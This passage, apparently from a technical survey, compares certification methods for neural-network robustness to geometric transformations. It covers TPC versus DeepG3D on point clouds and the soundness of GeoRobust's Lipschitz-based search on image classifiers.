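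Chu and colleagues use the same approach for tapering, where two tapers don't combine into one. A point inside the unit sphere moves by at most half the change in the taper parameter. With N points and M equal steps across the range from −R to R, every tapered object is therefore within R√N/(2M) of a sampled one, measured over all coordinates together. For 64 points, R = 0.2 and 100 steps, this bound is 0.008, so certifying noise of that size at each of the 101 sampled tapers covers all the tapers in between. Rotations about arbitrary axes also need such a grid, because rotations about different axes don't combine by adding their angles.

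### The comparison on twisting

TPC, the method of Chu and colleagues, certifies 83.8% of all test objects for twists of up to 20° either way. They compare this with 20.3% for DeepG3D, which is the 23.9% reported by Lorenz and colleagues converted into a share of all objects. Other rows of the comparison suggest that the two numbers measure more than the difference between smoothing and linear bounds:

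| Transformation | Pieces used by DeepG3D | DeepG3D | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation about z, ±20° | 2° | 81.8% | 84.2% |
| Rotation about z, ±60° | 2° | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| Rotation about three axes, ±5° | 2° | 49.6% | 69.2% |
| Shear, 0.03 | apparently none | 59.8% | 83.4% |
| Twist, ±20° | apparently none | 20.3% | 83.8% |
| Taper, ±0.2 | apparently none | 23.9% | 76.5% |

TPC leads by less than three percentage points where DeepG3D splits the range of a single angle into pieces, and by more than 60 where DeepG3D apparently covers the whole twist range in one pass. In one pass over ±10°, DeepG3D certified 76.1% of the correctly classified objects, so splitting the ±20° range would probably close much of the gap. The networks also differ, because Chu and colleagues trained theirs on randomly transformed copies of each object, using the transformation being certified, and rewarded consistent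 predictions across the copies. Their shear and taper ranges are slightly smaller than DeepG3D's, because they limit the combined size of the two shear parameters and use only one taper parameter.

TPC has a clearer advantage on large point clouds, where the bounds on max pooling get looser. For rotations of up to 3° about the vertical axis and 1,024 points, it certifies 90.5% of all objects, compared with 32.3% for DeepG3D. TPC certifies fewer objects (87.4%) with 128 points, because the network is less accurate and the vote is less clear with fewer points. With 1,024 points, TPC also certifies 83.8% of all objects against rotation by any angle about the vertical axis.

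### Searching for the worst transformation

GeoRobust, by Wang and colleagues, searches for the values of θ that give the lowest margin. It uses only the network's outputs and needs no special training or vote. It evaluates the margin at the center of the range, cuts the range into thirds, evaluates the new centers, and keeps cutting the boxes most likely to contain the minimum. If the margin is continuous, the search eventually gets as close to the true minimum as desired.

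It is hard to know when the search has come close enough to the minimum. DeepG's search has a proven Lipschitz constant for each pixel, but GeoRobust has none for the network, so it uses the steepest slope between the points it has evaluated. Suppose the margin is 2.0 at 0°, 1.9 at −20° and 1.8 at 20°. The steepest slope is 0.01 per degree, which gives an estimated minimum of 1.7 for the box within 10° of the last point. But these three values don't rule out a margin below zero at, say, 17°. Wang and colleagues call an image verified if the estimate is positive, even though it is not a sound bound.

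The estimates look plausible. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10° and 30° in either direction, GeoRobust's verified rates are 74.8% and 66.4%, exactly the shares of images on which a fine grid search found no error. But a grid search can miss the same narrow failures, so the agreement does not prove that the estimates are right.

GeoRobust takes 2.4 seconds for one parameter and 4.5 seconds for four on ResNet50, a standard ImageNet classifier, which is very fast for a network of this size. Wang and colleagues used it to compare 18 ImageNet classifiers under combined rotation, shift and scaling. The large version of BEiT, a vision transformer, did best, with 85.6% accuracy on unchanged images and 65.6% under attack. Its estimated minimum was positive for 58.2% of images. ResNet34 fell from 64.4% to 10.6% under attack. These results help identify weak networks, but they don't certify robustness.

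A proven Lipschitz constant for the margin would make the lower bound sound. Computing the smallest valid constant for a network is NP-hard, and using a larger one makes the search longer. The worst-case number of steps grows with the constant raised to the number of parameters, so with four parameters, a constant ten times too large could mean 10,000 times as many steps. A 2025 method by Zhang, Kouvaros and Lomuscio uses Hölder optimization, which relies on a weaker limit on how fast the function changes, but Cohen and colleagues classify it as unsound too.
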